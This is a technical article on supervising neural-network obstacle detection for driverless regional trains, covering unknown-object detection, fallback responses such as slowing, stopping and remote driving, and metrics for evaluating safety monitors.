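The researchers had no public railway images with real unknown objects, so they made their own from RailSem19, a public dataset of views from trains and trams. They used an image generator to replace objects with unusual ones, such as a dinosaur. There were only six known classes: train car, platform, rail, fence, person and pole.

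| Test set | IoU without object outlines | IoU with CutLER's outlines |
|---|---|---|
| Railway, inserted objects | 8.01% | 83.29% |
| Road, objects anywhere in the scene (RoadAnomaly) | 38.46% | 75.22% |
| Road, small obstacles on the roadway (RoadObstacle) | 6.79% | 49.16% |

Without the outlines, PROWL did poorly on the railway data because it marked vegetation and buildings, which were not on the list, as unknown. CutLER removed most of these detections by treating vegetation and buildings as background. But in an ordinary RailSem19 image, even the full method marked a car as unknown because cars were not on the list. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues also report that the method can fail when an image is too dark to show the objects in it.

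In Zeller's project, Fraunhofer's researchers also tried PROWL on generated images based on recordings from a railway test site. It marked a person, a car on the track, a shopping trolley on the track and a very small signal between two tracks as unknown. They counted the signal as correct because it was not on the list. They noted that prototypes from real images often did not match the dummies at the test site. These were individual examples without detection rates, so they show that PROWL can find such objects but not how often it misses them.

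The high score of 83.29% is not a reliable estimate of performance on the regional train. The road results suggest that small, distant obstacles are much harder to detect. DINOv2 divides an image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, so an adult 540 m from the regional train's camera is less than three patches tall. The image generator may also have left traces around the inserted objects that made them easier to find.

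Such a detector can run fast enough on small images, but these show distant people in little detail. De Martino and colleagues sped up PixOOD, a related method that stores 1,000 prototypes per class, from about 4 to 75 frames a second on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, using images 640 pixels wide. At that width, the distant adult would be about six pixels tall, which is less than half a patch.

### A fallen tree and a fogged image

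An image of a tree across the track on a clear day may be unlike anything in the training data, but it is well inside the ODD. The camera shows the scene properly, and the train needs a warning about the obstacle. The supervisor must reject a fogged image, however, because an empty track and a blocked one look the same in it.

Ordinary perception components often cannot report the tree themselves. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) describes this as a main drawback of single-camera AI, which cannot detect objects that nobody labelled during training. *RailVQA* (2026) gives an example in which a detector reports no objects in 20 frames while a bicycle lies across the left rail. Its software then marks the detector as unreliable and passes the images to a larger model, which finds the bicycle. However, a train could not treat every frame without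 detections as a warning, because most frames of open track contain no people or cars.

A single unfamiliarity score doesn't work for both trees and fog, because a distant tree barely changes the frame's average. The regional train's frame contains about 45,000 patches, and a tree 6 m wide and 1 m high at a distance of 540 m covers about 14 of them. If a normal patch scores 0.1 and a tree patch 0.9, the tree raises the average by 0.00025. Haze that raises every patch to 0.2 increases the average by 0.1, or 400 times as much. A threshold low enough to detect the tree would therefore also reject frames with harmless haze.

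Using the highest score in the frame would flag the tree, but also the small signal that PROWL marked. Rejecting the frame would also send the train the wrong message, because it means that the camera cannot be trusted, and the train might respond by slowing down or asking a remote operator for help. A warning about an unknown object on the track includes the object's position and means that the train has to brake now.

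Road research has had the same problem. *Generalize or Detect?* (2024) found that an earlier method, RPL, gave high uncertainty both to unknown objects and to scenes whose general appearance had changed. Its own method gives the objects higher scores than the changed conditions. *ATTA* (Gao, Yan and He, 2023) separates the two more clearly. It first uses simple features of the whole image to decide whether conditions have changed, then more complex features to look for unknown objects pixel by pixel. When conditions have changed, its system adapts the model, whereas a train's supervisor could reject the frame.

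PROWL's score has a different problem, because it rescales similarity within each frame. In a clear frame with similarities between 0.2 and 0.9, a pixel at 0.4 gets *w* = 0.71 and counts as unknown. In a fogged frame with similarities between 0.1 and 0.3, a pixel at 0.25 gets *w* = 0.25 and counts as known, although it resembles the prototypes less. The least similar pixel always gets *w* = 1, even in an ordinary frame. The score can therefore help locate an odd object, but it cannot show whether the whole image is fit for use.

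To detect obstacles, several railway teams avoid measuring how unfamiliar the whole scene is. Brucker, Cramariuc and colleagues (2023), in *Local and Global Information in Obstacle Detection on Railway Tracks*, trained a small network to recognise normal track from local patterns and added a component that generates an image of the same scene without obstacles. Their method outperformed other learned methods on images with artificial obstacles. dida's *Anomaly Detection in Track Scenes* describes a system for Deutsche Bahn that estimates the distance at each pixel and looks for anything that sticks out from the surface it stands on. dida had to build it without examples of anomalous objects or an agreed meaning of "anomalous". A person on a platform, for example, sticks out but is normal there. Trescher, in *Anomaly detection in track scenes*, writes that the final system applies a separate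 anomaly model after it has found the objects.

In *A Universal Railway Obstacle Detection System Based on Optical-Flow Guided Semi-Supervised Segmentation*, Guo, Cao and colleagues trained a network to outline the track area instead of learning every possible obstacle. They made 10,000 training images by pasting people, animals and random textured shapes onto fewer than 100 pictures of empty track. They tested the network with a fixed camera at a 70 m site that can produce artificial rain and fog. The average IoU fell from 0.93 at 5–10 m to 0.73 at 50–70 m. Branches, the test obstacles most like a fallen tree, were the hardest, with an IoU of 0.58 at the longest range.

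This is encouraging for unknown objects at short range, since the training images contained no rocks, parcels or branches. But all the images showed the same track, and the tests stopped far short of the regional train's 540 m. The training images also included fog, so a foggy image can resemble the training data even when the fog hides a distant obstacle. A check on image fitness therefore has to consider how far the camera can see, as well as whether the image resembles the training data.

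A supervisor should keep the two results separate:

| Scene | Unknown object on the track? | Image fit for use? | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallen tree on a clear day | Yes | Yes | Accept the frame and report an obstacle |
| Thick fog with nothing visible | None found | No | Reject the frame |
| Fallen tree faintly visible in thick fog | Yes | No | Reject the frame and still report an obstacle |
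| Unlisted signal between two tracks | No, it stands beside the track | Yes | Accept the frame |

The last row requires data on where the train's track runs and, ideally, on which fixed equipment stands beside it. A digital map can help with both.

### Why the detector needs its own safety argument

When a learned detector supervises a neural network, safety depends partly on the detector, which is itself a neural network. Prashant and Easwaran, in *PAC-Based Formal Verification for Out-of-Distribution Data Detection*, explain that such a detector's performance is difficult to guarantee because it is hard to say what makes a complex input out-of-distribution.

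Tests with sample objects only partly show how well a detector finds unfamiliar obstacles. If it finds all of 300 independently chosen obstacles, engineers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of obstacles of that kind. If the sample consisted of mannequins and boxes, they would learn little about how well it detects branches. Bouketta, Niar and Ouarnoughi (2026), in *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems*, reviewed 68 studies and concluded that many methods do well in controlled experiments but fail to carry over to real railway data and hardware.

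A detector's false-alarm rate can depend heavily on which part of the image is scored. De Martino and colleagues tested PixOOD on the road dataset LostAndFound, where the usual scoring counts only pixels on the road and pavement. With the threshold low enough to find 95% of the obstacle pixels, the best version wrongly marked 1.81% of normal pixels. When the team scored the whole image, this rose to 70.49%. Engineers could limit a train's detector to the track, but the safety argument would then also have to cover the network that finds the track. In Giannico and colleagues' system, that network produced broken outlines when an obstacle lay on the rails.

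A railway would also need evidence for its choice of threshold. PROWL's best value of *w* ranged from 0.55 to 0.70 across three road datasets, and the best setting for CutLER ranged from 0.2 to 0.7. A railway that chose these values on one line would have to show that they still worked on another. It would have to repeat this work after retraining any network that supplies the features, because the distances would change.

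Even a detector that passes all these tests can fail when engineers move it to the train's computer. De Martino and colleagues found that part of DINOv2 became numerically unstable at reduced precision on the Jetson, and its output was almost nothing like the correct output. They fixed this by replacing the affected calculation. The fault did not appear on a desktop computer, so engineers need to test the final software on the onboard hardware. To catch this kind of fault in service, the train could also run a few stored images through the detector at regular intervals and compare the scores with known values.

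*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats such detectors as only one part of monitoring, alongside checks on sensors, context, data flow, and the model's delay and outputs. This combination suits trains well because a visibility sensor can reveal thick fog that a learned detector fails to flag, and the detector can cover cases that no written rule describes.

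## What the train does when camera input is rejected

When the supervisor rejects a frame, the decision function can briefly keep using the last accepted result, rely on LiDAR or radar, slow the train, stop it, or hand control to a remote operator. Each fallback depends on other equipment and creates its own hazard.

European specifications do not yet define how a train should react when camera input is rejected. *Safety analysis for ATO functions* (Foreste, Viacava and colleagues, 2025) covers the R2DATO modules that drive the train and stand in for the driver. It allows the function that chooses a reaction to an incident to fail at most 10⁻⁷ times an hour, or once in ten million hours (SIL 2). But it excludes perception and remote driving and lists the train's specific reactions to dangerous situations as an open point, so a supplier cannot learn from it which reaction to choose when the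 camera is unusable.

Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska, in *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control*, are more specific. Their proposed controller has four modes:

| Mode | When the train enters it | How it gets back to normal |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous, normal | All essential functions work | – |
| Autonomous, degraded | A temporary fault, or an uncertain position | Automatically, once the fault clears |
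| Remote control | A permanent fault, with a working remote link | Manual reset |
| Manual control | A permanent fault and no remote link | Manual reset |

If obstacle detection fails, the train makes an emergency stop and enters degraded mode. Fixed rules without machine learning choose the mode, so engineers can certify this part under existing railway standards. However, the design is a thought experiment and assumes that normal mode works in any weather. Only faults and disruptions trigger a change of mode, so a railway would have to add a trigger for leaving the ODD.

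### How far the last accepted frame reaches

The regional train's stopping distance of 540 m from 120 km/h assumes a deceleration of 1.1 m/s², the Dutch train's full braking capacity. A railway can't count on that rate on damp rails. At a more cautious 0.7 m/s², braking alone takes *v*²/2*a* = 33.3²/1.4 ≈ 790 m, and the one-second delay adds 33 m.

Suppose the last accepted frame shows 540 m of clear track, and the supervisor rejects every frame after it. If the train brakes at 0.7 m/s², it is still moving at 72 km/h when it reaches the end of that stretch, and it travels nearly 290 m further before stopping, over track that no accepted frame has shown. At 1.1 m/s², it stops about two metres before the end. Braking hard at once would therefore be the safest response to a rejection, but a train that did this whenever a raindrop on the lens caused a rejection would be unusable.

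### Waiting for several rejected frames

A persistence rule makes the train act only after several rejections. In the meantime, the decision function holds the last accepted result. It needs a working clock and speed sensor to update the distance to each known object as the train moves. At ten frames a second, waiting for five rejected frames takes half a second and adds about 17 m to the stopping distance. Even at full braking capacity, the regional train would then stop about 15 m beyond the track it had checked. The new hazard is that someone could step onto the track during the wait.

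Continuing to assume that a detected obstacle is there is much safer than continuing to assume that the track is clear. Braakman and colleagues apply this in the Dutch train, whose software keeps the stopping point for an obstacle for some time after the detection disappears. This prevents the train from moving off too early when the network fails to detect someone for a few frames.

The five-frame rule also conflicts with the 400 ms age limit in the regional train's supervisor. The supervisor may not reject the fifth frame until 640 ms after the camera captured the last accepted one. That acceptance expires sooner, so the train reacts after only two rejections. Engineers could extend the limit to 650 ms for doubtful images and keep 400 ms for missing ones, or reduce the number of rejected frames the rule requires.

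Requiring five rejections in a row can also miss a persistent problem. Rain on the lens might repeatedly produce four bad frames and then a good one. The supervisor would then reject 80% of the frames without ever reaching five in a row. Requiring five rejections among the last ten frames avoids this.

Some faults shouldn't have to persist before the train reacts. The Dutch train applies its emergency brake if it loses the connection to the perception unit, and its full service brake, the strongest normal braking, if the unit is connected but reports that it isn't working. Reacting at once makes sense because a missing result is unambiguous, whereas a low edge count may come from a snowy field. Haxthausen and colleagues compare two detection channels and report a fault only if the channels contradict each other "over a longer time period", but they don't say how long. A railway would have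 to set that figure from its own stopping distances.

### Slowing to match the camera's range

Slowing down helps if the camera can still detect people, but not as far ahead as usual. If detection is reliable to a distance *R*, the highest speed from which the train can stop within it is

*v* = −*at* + √(*a*²*t*² + 2*aR*)

where *a* is the braking rate and *t* the delay. At 0.7 m/s², this gives:

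| Reliable range | Highest speed, no delay | Highest speed, one-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| 540 m | 99 km/h | 96 km/h |
| 300 m | 74 km/h | 71 km/h |
| 150 m | 52 km/h | 50 km/h |
| 70 m | 36 km/h | 33 km/h |
| 50 m | 30 km/h | 28 km/h |

The first row shows that the regional train can run at its top speed of 120 km/h only if it can brake hard. If slippery rails limit braking to 0.7 m/s², the train has to stay below 96 km/h even with a perfect camera image.

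To use the other rows, the train needs to know its current range, and it can't determine that from a rejection alone. Engineers can test a second, slower tier of the ODD in advance. When visibility is about 830 m, a person 300 m away keeps a third of their contrast, the same as a person 540 m away at the normal visibility limit of 1,500 m. The person at 300 m also appears 66 pixels tall, compared with 37 at 540 m. The railway could therefore test the network in visibility between 830 and 1,500 m and, if the network performed well, allow 71 km/h in those conditions. For visibility below 830 m, the railway would need another tier or another fallback.

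If the range turns out to be shorter than expected, the train may still hit someone. Slowing from 120 to 71 km/h cuts its kinetic energy by about two thirds, and Braakman and colleagues give the same reason for braking even when a collision is unavoidable. But slow running also lengthens journeys. Their trial train, with a safety driver on board, ran much faster on the main line than its camera's range allowed, and they suggest considering a limit of 30 km/h there. At that speed, the 8 km between Hengelo and Enschede would take 16 minutes, compared with 9 to 13 minutes, including a stop, in the trial runs. Where level crossings close when a train reaches a fixed point on the approach, slower trains also keep the barriers down longer, which may tempt people to cross anyway.

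### Relying on LiDAR or radar

A train can keep moving after its camera fails if it has a second sensor with its own power, its own detection software and a range that engineers have measured without the camera. The published figures for the Dutch train do not quite meet the last condition, because the sensor box that held the LiDAR also held ordinary cameras. The box detected a person consistently at 70 m, compared with 50 m for the stereo camera, but most of the extra range came from a camera with a zoom lens. With braking at 0.7 m/s², a range of 70 m allows 33 km/h. The team also tried detection from LiDAR points alone, but only with the train standing still, and reports that it "showed potential".

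Haxthausen and colleagues conclude from a US government study that no available sensor is reliable enough to detect obstacles alone. They also note that radar can produce false readings from reflections outside its main beam. A train that falls back on one sensor will therefore fail to detect more people or brake needlessly more often, and it can no longer compare sensors to check for errors.

LiDAR would be most useful where camera failure is predictable. The regional train's ODD excludes tunnels, so the train needs a fallback for every tunnel on its line. If LiDAR alone could detect people at 70 m, the train could pass through a 1 km tunnel at 33 km/h in just under two minutes.

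### Choosing where to stop

If no sensor can check the track, the train has to stop. Stopping is the usual last resort because it needs only working brakes and a software link to them. But the train can still stop in a bad place, even if it doesn't hit an obstacle.

Foreste and colleagues discuss this problem for passenger alarms. Under current European rules, a train brakes automatically if the driver doesn't acknowledge an alarm within ten seconds. On a driverless train, the alarm might go to a control centre, but the radio link may not work everywhere on the line. Braking because nobody answered might be dangerous in a tunnel or during a fire. For fires, they propose that the train continue to a station or rescue point and open its doors there. Continuing is harder to justify after a camera rejection, because nothing would have checked the track ahead.

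A digital map can often help the train avoid stopping in a tunnel, on a bridge or on a level crossing. Suppose the supervisor rejects the camera's frames when a regional train is 600 m from a tunnel 300 m long. If the train brakes at 0.7 m/s², it stops after about 830 m, inside the tunnel. At 1.1 m/s², it stops about 60 m before the entrance. The decision function should therefore compare the predicted stopping point with the map before it chooses how hard to brake.

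Emergency braking can also throw standing passengers to the floor, and on slippery rails it can lock and damage the wheels. If the train then stands between stations for long, passengers may force the doors and climb down onto the track. When camera input is rejected but no obstacle has been detected, full service braking is usually better. Haxthausen and colleagues prescribe an emergency stop when obstacle detection as a whole has failed, but a rejected camera frame doesn't amount to that failure if a second sensor still works. When the distance to an obstacle is known, their controller uses the service brake if that is enough and the emergency brake otherwise.

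### Handing over to a remote operator

Europe's Rail's *Migration scenarios for Remote Driving* (2026) treats remote driving as both a standalone service and a fallback for GoA 4. The Dutch trial tested the fallback with drivers in Utrecht, 116 km from the line. A remote driver could brake the moving train but took over driving only after it had stopped. The takeover also worked when the train had stopped itself because it no longer met the conditions for automatic running. Haxthausen and colleagues likewise require a stop before remote driving begins. The train therefore still stops, but remote driving can get it moving again without waiting for a driver to reach it.

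The operator needs a radio link, live video and a way to apply the brakes. The video may come from the camera whose input the supervisor has just rejected. An operator may recognise a harmless cause, such as an unusual snowy scene, and drive on. In thick fog, though, a person watching a screen can't see farther than the network can, and the video arrives with a delay. The operator, like the train, would have to drive slowly enough to stop within the visible distance. If the link or the video fails, the train in Haxthausen and colleagues' design stops again and waits for a driver to board or another locomotive to tow it.

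Bad weather also affects many trains at once. If fog stops 20 trains and two operators each need ten minutes to clear a train, the last two trains wait an hour and a half for an operator. A railway that plans its staffing around isolated faults would have far too few operators in such weather.

### Returning to normal operation

If the same threshold governs both leaving and re-entering the ODD, a reading that hovers around it makes the train alternate between slowing and accelerating. Haxthausen and colleagues propose a controller with this weakness. It enters degraded mode when its confidence in the train's position falls to a set minimum, and leaves degraded mode as soon as the confidence rises above that minimum.

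Setting the re-entry threshold above the cut-off solves this. If the regional train's visibility readings centre on its cut-off of 1,665 m, about half of them fail. The sensor's standard error is 100 m, so only about 1% of those readings would reach a re-entry threshold of 1,900 m by chance. Requiring ten seconds of such readings makes a false return very unlikely.

The train should leave normal operation quickly and return to it slowly, because a delay in leaving has much worse consequences than a delay in returning. At 120 km/h, each second of delay in leaving adds 33 m to the stopping distance. Spending ten extra seconds at 71 km/h before returning to 120 km/h adds only about four seconds to the journey.

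Whether the return should be automatic depends on the cause. Fog clears on its own, so the train can resume once the readings recover. A camera that has slipped out of position might pass its angle check for a while by chance, so someone should inspect it and reset the system by hand. This matches the distinction between temporary and permanent faults in the four-mode design, although the software has to recognise which kind of fault has occurred.

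### Warning before the limit

Every fallback so far begins after the camera has become unreliable. Suppose the regional train enters fog at 120 km/h and the camera's reliable range suddenly drops to 300 m. If there is an obstacle at that distance, the train hits it at about 98 km/h when braking at 0.7 m/s², or at 82 km/h with full braking capacity. The supervisor cannot prevent this collision even if it reports the fog correctly and immediately.

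To enter the fog at 71 km/h instead, the train has to start slowing earlier. Braking at 0.7 m/s² takes 19 seconds and 513 m, or about 20 seconds and 550 m with the one-second delay. If the supervisor gives this much warning, the train can stop before the same obstacle. If the supervisor reports the fog only when the train enters it, the train runs too fast for its camera for those 20 seconds, however few frames the persistence rule requires.

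The supervisor can warn of tunnels and low sun minutes ahead by using the map and the clock. For fog, it can track how fast visibility is falling. If visibility drops by 20 m a second, a warning threshold 400 m above the limit gives 20 seconds' notice. A train ahead could also report where its camera lost range. Mud can hit the lens without warning, so the train still needs a fallback for sudden rejections.

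Some warnings will prove unnecessary, but they delay the train only briefly. If the train accelerates at 0.5 m/s², slowing to 71 km/h and speeding up again adds about nine seconds to the journey. An unnecessary stop adds nearly a minute even if the train sets off again at once, and far more if it has to wait for a remote operator.

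## Measuring how well a supervisor works

A supervisor that rejects too many frames delays trains, and one that rejects too few lets them run towards people the network has missed. Engineers measure how often each happens by running the network and the supervisor on labelled frames, for which they know the correct answer. The result depends heavily on what they count as success.

### Unusual images and wrong answers

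Researchers usually test a detector for unfamiliar images by mixing ordinary test images with images from another source and scoring how well the detector separates them. This score doesn't take into account whether the network's answers are correct. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that researchers should instead count how many of the network's errors the detector rejects.

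To see how much the difference matters, they simulated a perfect detector that rejects every unusual image and accepts every ordinary one. They tried it with 27 sets of unusual images and two network designs. When the unusual images showed objects of unknown classes, in most cases the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also misclassified some ordinary images. It missed even more when the unusual images were altered copies of ordinary ones.

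The perfect detector also rejected many images that the network classified correctly. In one example, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the original photographs to 80.4% after a mild increase in brightness and 37.9% after a strong one. There is no obvious brightness at which the images become "unusual". A detector that rejected all the mildly brightened images would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one.

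The choice of score can also change which detector looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six real detectors and found that scoring them on unusual images gave a different ranking from scoring them on errors. They also found an easy improvement, which is to remove the training images that the network gets wrong before fitting the detector. For one detector, this raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77% without a noticeable loss of precision.

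Unusual conditions are still useful as test categories. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues point out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2025) that a monitor may detect errors well under one threat and badly under another, so tests should include every threat the safety analysis identifies. For a train, that means counting errors separately in fog, snow and low sun.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

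Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three metrics. In their simplest form, all three are shares of the test frames:

- Safety gain (SG) is the share of frames on which the model is wrong and the supervisor rejects.
- Residual hazard (RH) is the share on which the model is wrong and the supervisor accepts.
- Availability cost (AC) is the share on which the model is right and the supervisor rejects.

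For *n* frames, let *f*(*xᵢ*) be the model's answer for frame *xᵢ*, *yᵢ* the correct answer, and *mᵢ* the verdict, with 1 for rejection and 0 for acceptance. If square brackets equal 1 when the condition inside them holds and 0 otherwise, then

SG = (1/*n*) Σ [*f*(*xᵢ*) ≠ *yᵢ* and *mᵢ* = 1]

RH = (1/*n*) Σ [*f*(*xᵢ*) ≠ *yᵢ* and *mᵢ* = 0]

AC = (1/*n*) Σ [*f*(*xᵢ*) = *yᵢ* and *mᵢ* = 1]

Suppose the model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 frames:

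| | Model wrong | Model right |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor rejects | 70 | 90 |
| Supervisor accepts | 30 | 810 |

The safety gain is 7%, the residual hazard is 3% and the availability cost is 9%. Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the model's error rate, here 10%, because the supervisor can reject errors but cannot correct them. The supervisor catches 70% of the errors, and 90 of its 160 rejections (56%) are unnecessary.

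None of the three numbers is enough on its own to judge a supervisor. A supervisor that rejected every frame would have no residual hazard, but its availability cost would be 90%. It is more useful to compare a supervisor with one that rejects the same number of frames at random. Rejecting 160 random frames would catch about 16 errors, so this supervisor did much better than chance by catching 70.

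Guerin and colleagues' full definitions cover everything that happens after a frame. They compare the system's expected safety with the monitor, without it, and with a perfect model. If *S* is the expected safety score and *P* the expected progress of the journey, then

SG = *S*(with monitor) − *S*(without monitor)

RH = *S*(perfect model) − *S*(with monitor)

AC = *P*(without monitor) − *P*(with monitor)

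This version can weight a missed person on the track more heavily than a missed person on a platform, whereas counting frames weights them equally.

### The runway experiment

The most useful test of several kinds of monitor together comes from aviation. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, used a camera and a neural network to find the runway as an aircraft comes in to land. Their written ODD has four conditions:

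1. The runway has distinctive markings.
2. The aircraft is inside the landing cone of exactly one runway.
3. The whole runway is visible in the image.
4. It is clear daylight, without fog, rain or other bad weather.

The landing cone limits the aircraft's position and attitude. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and roll no more than 10 degrees either way.

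The images came from LARD, a public dataset made with Google Earth Studio. The team kept only the 7,868 of its 12,212 training images (about 64%) that lay inside the landing cone. It trained YOLOv5-n, a small, fast object detector, on 6,410 images of 22 runways and used 1,458 images of five others for validation. The team split the data by runway because a random split would have put near-identical images of the same runway in both sets. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways.

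Three monitors checked each image in turn. The ODD monitor compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the landing cone, but had no weather data. The image-statistics monitor checked brightness, saturation, entropy and edges against limits derived from the training images, as in the air taxi study. The third monitor checked the values in the network's last layer for signs of error. During training, the team had recorded these values for every correct detection, sorted them into groups and drawn a box around each group. The monitor rejected any detection whose values fell outside all the boxes.

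An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway or reported one that was not there. A detection matched a runway only if their IoU was at least 0.7, so some errors were runways that the detector had found but outlined imprecisely.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
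| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image statistics | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Boxes | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

(The detector's reported recall of 78.1% implies errors on at least 21.9% of the images, since each shows one runway, so the paper's figures don't fit together exactly.)

With all three monitors, the system accepted incorrect outputs for 10.5% of images, about half as many as without them. It rejected 40.8% of all images, and about three quarters of those rejections (31.1% of all images) were unnecessary. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

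The last column, which follows from the other three, makes the result look weaker still. When the system accepted an image, the chance of an error was 17.7%, compared with 20.2% without any monitors. Rejecting 40.8% of the images at random would have caught errors on 8.2% of all images, and the monitors caught only slightly more, at 9.7%. Most of the fall in residual hazard therefore came from using the detector less often, rather than from recognising when it was wrong. The box monitor caught the most errors per rejected image. The detector was wrong on 38% of the images that this monitor rejected, compared with 22% for the ODD monitor and 21% for image statistics.

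This comparison is a little unfair to the ODD monitor, which is meant to reject images from outside the landing cone whether or not the detector gets them right. Every correct answer it rejects still counts as lost availability. Similar rules helped much more on the air taxi flights, but those flights broke the limits by wide margins, whereas many of the rejected runway images may have been only slightly outside the cone.

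### Noise, fog and frosted glass

Dario and colleagues also altered the test images in five ways, each at three levels of severity. The ODD monitor could not respond to these changes, because the aircraft's position and attitude stayed the same. The image-statistics monitor responded very unevenly:

| Images | Model errors | Errors accepted | Correct outputs rejected | All images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
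| Unaltered | 20.2% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.1% |
| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 0% | 18.4% | 100% |
| Medium defocus blur | 42.1% | 0% | 57.9% | 100% |
| Medium fog | 26.1% | 6.2% | 58.7% | 78.6% |
| Medium frosted-glass blur | 38.6% | 32.7% | 13.4% | 19.4% |

Under heavy noise, the monitor caught every error, but only because it rejected every image. That is sensible when the model is wrong on four out of five images. Under medium frosted-glass blur, the model made nearly twice as many errors as on unaltered images, yet the monitor rejected almost the same share of images as before and missed about 85% of the errors (32.7/38.6). This blur moves pixels short distances, so it probably leaves brightness, saturation and entropy almost unchanged and preserves many of the abrupt changes that count as edges.

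Fog had the opposite effect. The model performed fairly well in medium fog, but the monitor rejected more than three quarters of the images. The change in an image's statistics therefore poorly predicted how much harder the image was for the model.

The box monitor did not fill these gaps. It caught only 6% of the errors under heavy noise. One likely reason is that, like other output checks, it has nothing to check when the detector misses the runway. Together, the two monitors still missed 71% of the errors on images with medium frosted-glass blur.

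### What carries over to trains

The percentages do not carry over to trains. The images were synthetic, the ODD was for an aircraft, and the detector was small and had a high error rate. Each image also contained exactly one runway, so an empty list of detections was always wrong, whereas on a train an empty list is nearly always right, but dangerous in the rare cases when it is wrong.

Because of this difference, a railway has to calculate the metrics separately for frames with an obstacle on the track. Otherwise, the millions of frames of clear track will hide the misses. Suppose a person is on the track in one frame in 100,000, and the network misses that person in 10% of such frames. Even without a supervisor, the residual hazard from missed people is only one frame in a million.

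The definition of an error would also have to change. An imprecise outline matters when an aircraft works out its position from the runway's edges. It matters much less when a train detects a person on the track, as long as the software places the person on the right track and gets the distance roughly right.

Railways can reuse the method. Checking the training data against the written ODD removed over a third of the runway images, and a railway could make the same check with records of train position, speed and weather. Instead of splitting the data by runway, a railway would split it by line, or at least by location. Testing moderate faults as well as severe ones is equally important, because a supervisor tested only with heavy noise would have seemed perfect.

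### Other benchmarks

An early attempt at a common test came from the car industry. *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2019) combined four pairs of datasets into six test cases, including sunny and foggy motorways, and proposed seven metrics. Most of these measure how well the supervisor separates unusual images from normal ones, but they also include a risk-coverage curve, which plots the model's error rate on accepted images against the share of images accepted. In one example, the curve never reached zero risk because the model made errors even on the images that the supervisor scored as most normal.

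Tests of whether a monitor can detect missed objects have given modest results. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) describes a monitor for a LiDAR-based detector in cars. It uses simple statistics from inside the detector over several frames to estimate whether the detector has missed a road user in a corridor up to 50 m ahead. On 6,019 test frames, 15.25% of which contained a miss, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.686 for a single-frame version.

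To catch 95% of the frames in which the detector missed an object, the monitor also had to reject about 76% of the frames without misses. In the three metrics, that is a safety gain of 14.5%, a residual hazard of 0.8% and an availability cost of 64%. A monitor that used the detector's confidence did worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.436, probably because frames with misses tend to contain more objects and therefore more confident detections. LiDAR data differ from camera images, but missed objects pose the same difficulty in both.

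Railway benchmarks mostly measure the detector rather than its supervisor. *SynRailObs* (2025) describes a synthetic dataset for detecting obstacles on the track. Its event test classifies 15 seconds of video, at 10 frames a second, by a vote over the 150 single-frame results. Models trained on the dataset classified more than 90% of events correctly, although detection in single images was much worse in fog and darkness. A train at 120 km/h covers 500 m in those 15 seconds, and about 250 m in the 7.6 seconds needed for even a bare majority of 76 frames. The voting result is therefore weak evidence of whether the train would have been warned in time.

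*Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* measures a railway monitor and reports a considerable gain in precision for a small loss of recall. However, that monitor removes false detections of signs, and the tests used generated images. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023) proposed a preliminary metric for obstacle detection on railways, intended to help predict the number of accidents in a given ODD. Its author knew of no earlier proposal.

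### From frames to hours

A camera that delivers 10 frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour, so small rates quickly add up:

| False rejections per frame | Rejected frames per hour |
|---|---|
| 31.1%, as in the runway test | about 11,200 |
| 1% | 360 |
| 0.1% | 36 |
| 0.01% | 3.6 |

*Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (Rashidi, 2026) converted false-alarm rates into false alarms an hour for surveillance cameras. It tested detectors for unusual events on four datasets, with thresholds set to catch 90% of the unusual frames. At 10 frames a second, the median was about 31,900 false alarms an hour. When a detector had learned what was normal from a different scene, the figure was about 32,500, no better than flagging 90% of all frames at random. The detectors were deliberately simple, but the result is a warning against using a supervisor on a new railway line without testing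 it there.

How often the train slows down depends on how the rejected frames are grouped, as well as how many there are. Suppose the train slows down only when at least five of ten consecutive frames are rejected. At a false rejection rate of 0.1%, the 36 false rejections an hour would never slow the train if they were spread out, but would slow it three times if they came in three runs of 12.

Guerin and colleagues measured how much this can matter, using a simulated car with a pedestrian detector. In each run, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. The monitor stopped the car if the image lost too much contrast or if a detection appeared implausibly suddenly. Over 53 runs with different image faults, the results depended strongly on the unit of measurement:

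| Unit | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames with detection errors | 18.7% | 6.0% | 6.5% |
| Accidents and driving time | 7.5% | 7.5% | 80.0% |

The monitor caught three quarters of the errors in individual frames, with few false rejections. However, it prevented only half of the accidents, and it cut the car's driving time by 80% because a single false rejection ended the run. Only about eight runs (15%) had an accident, so "half" is a rough figure. The simulated car also stopped instantly and never set off again, so the result overstates the running time lost by a train that can slow down and recover.

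False rejections can make a system less safe as well as less available. In another of their tests, a drone had to choose an emergency landing site, and rejecting a good site sometimes left it with only worse ones. A false rejection that stops a train in a tunnel could also put the train at greater risk.

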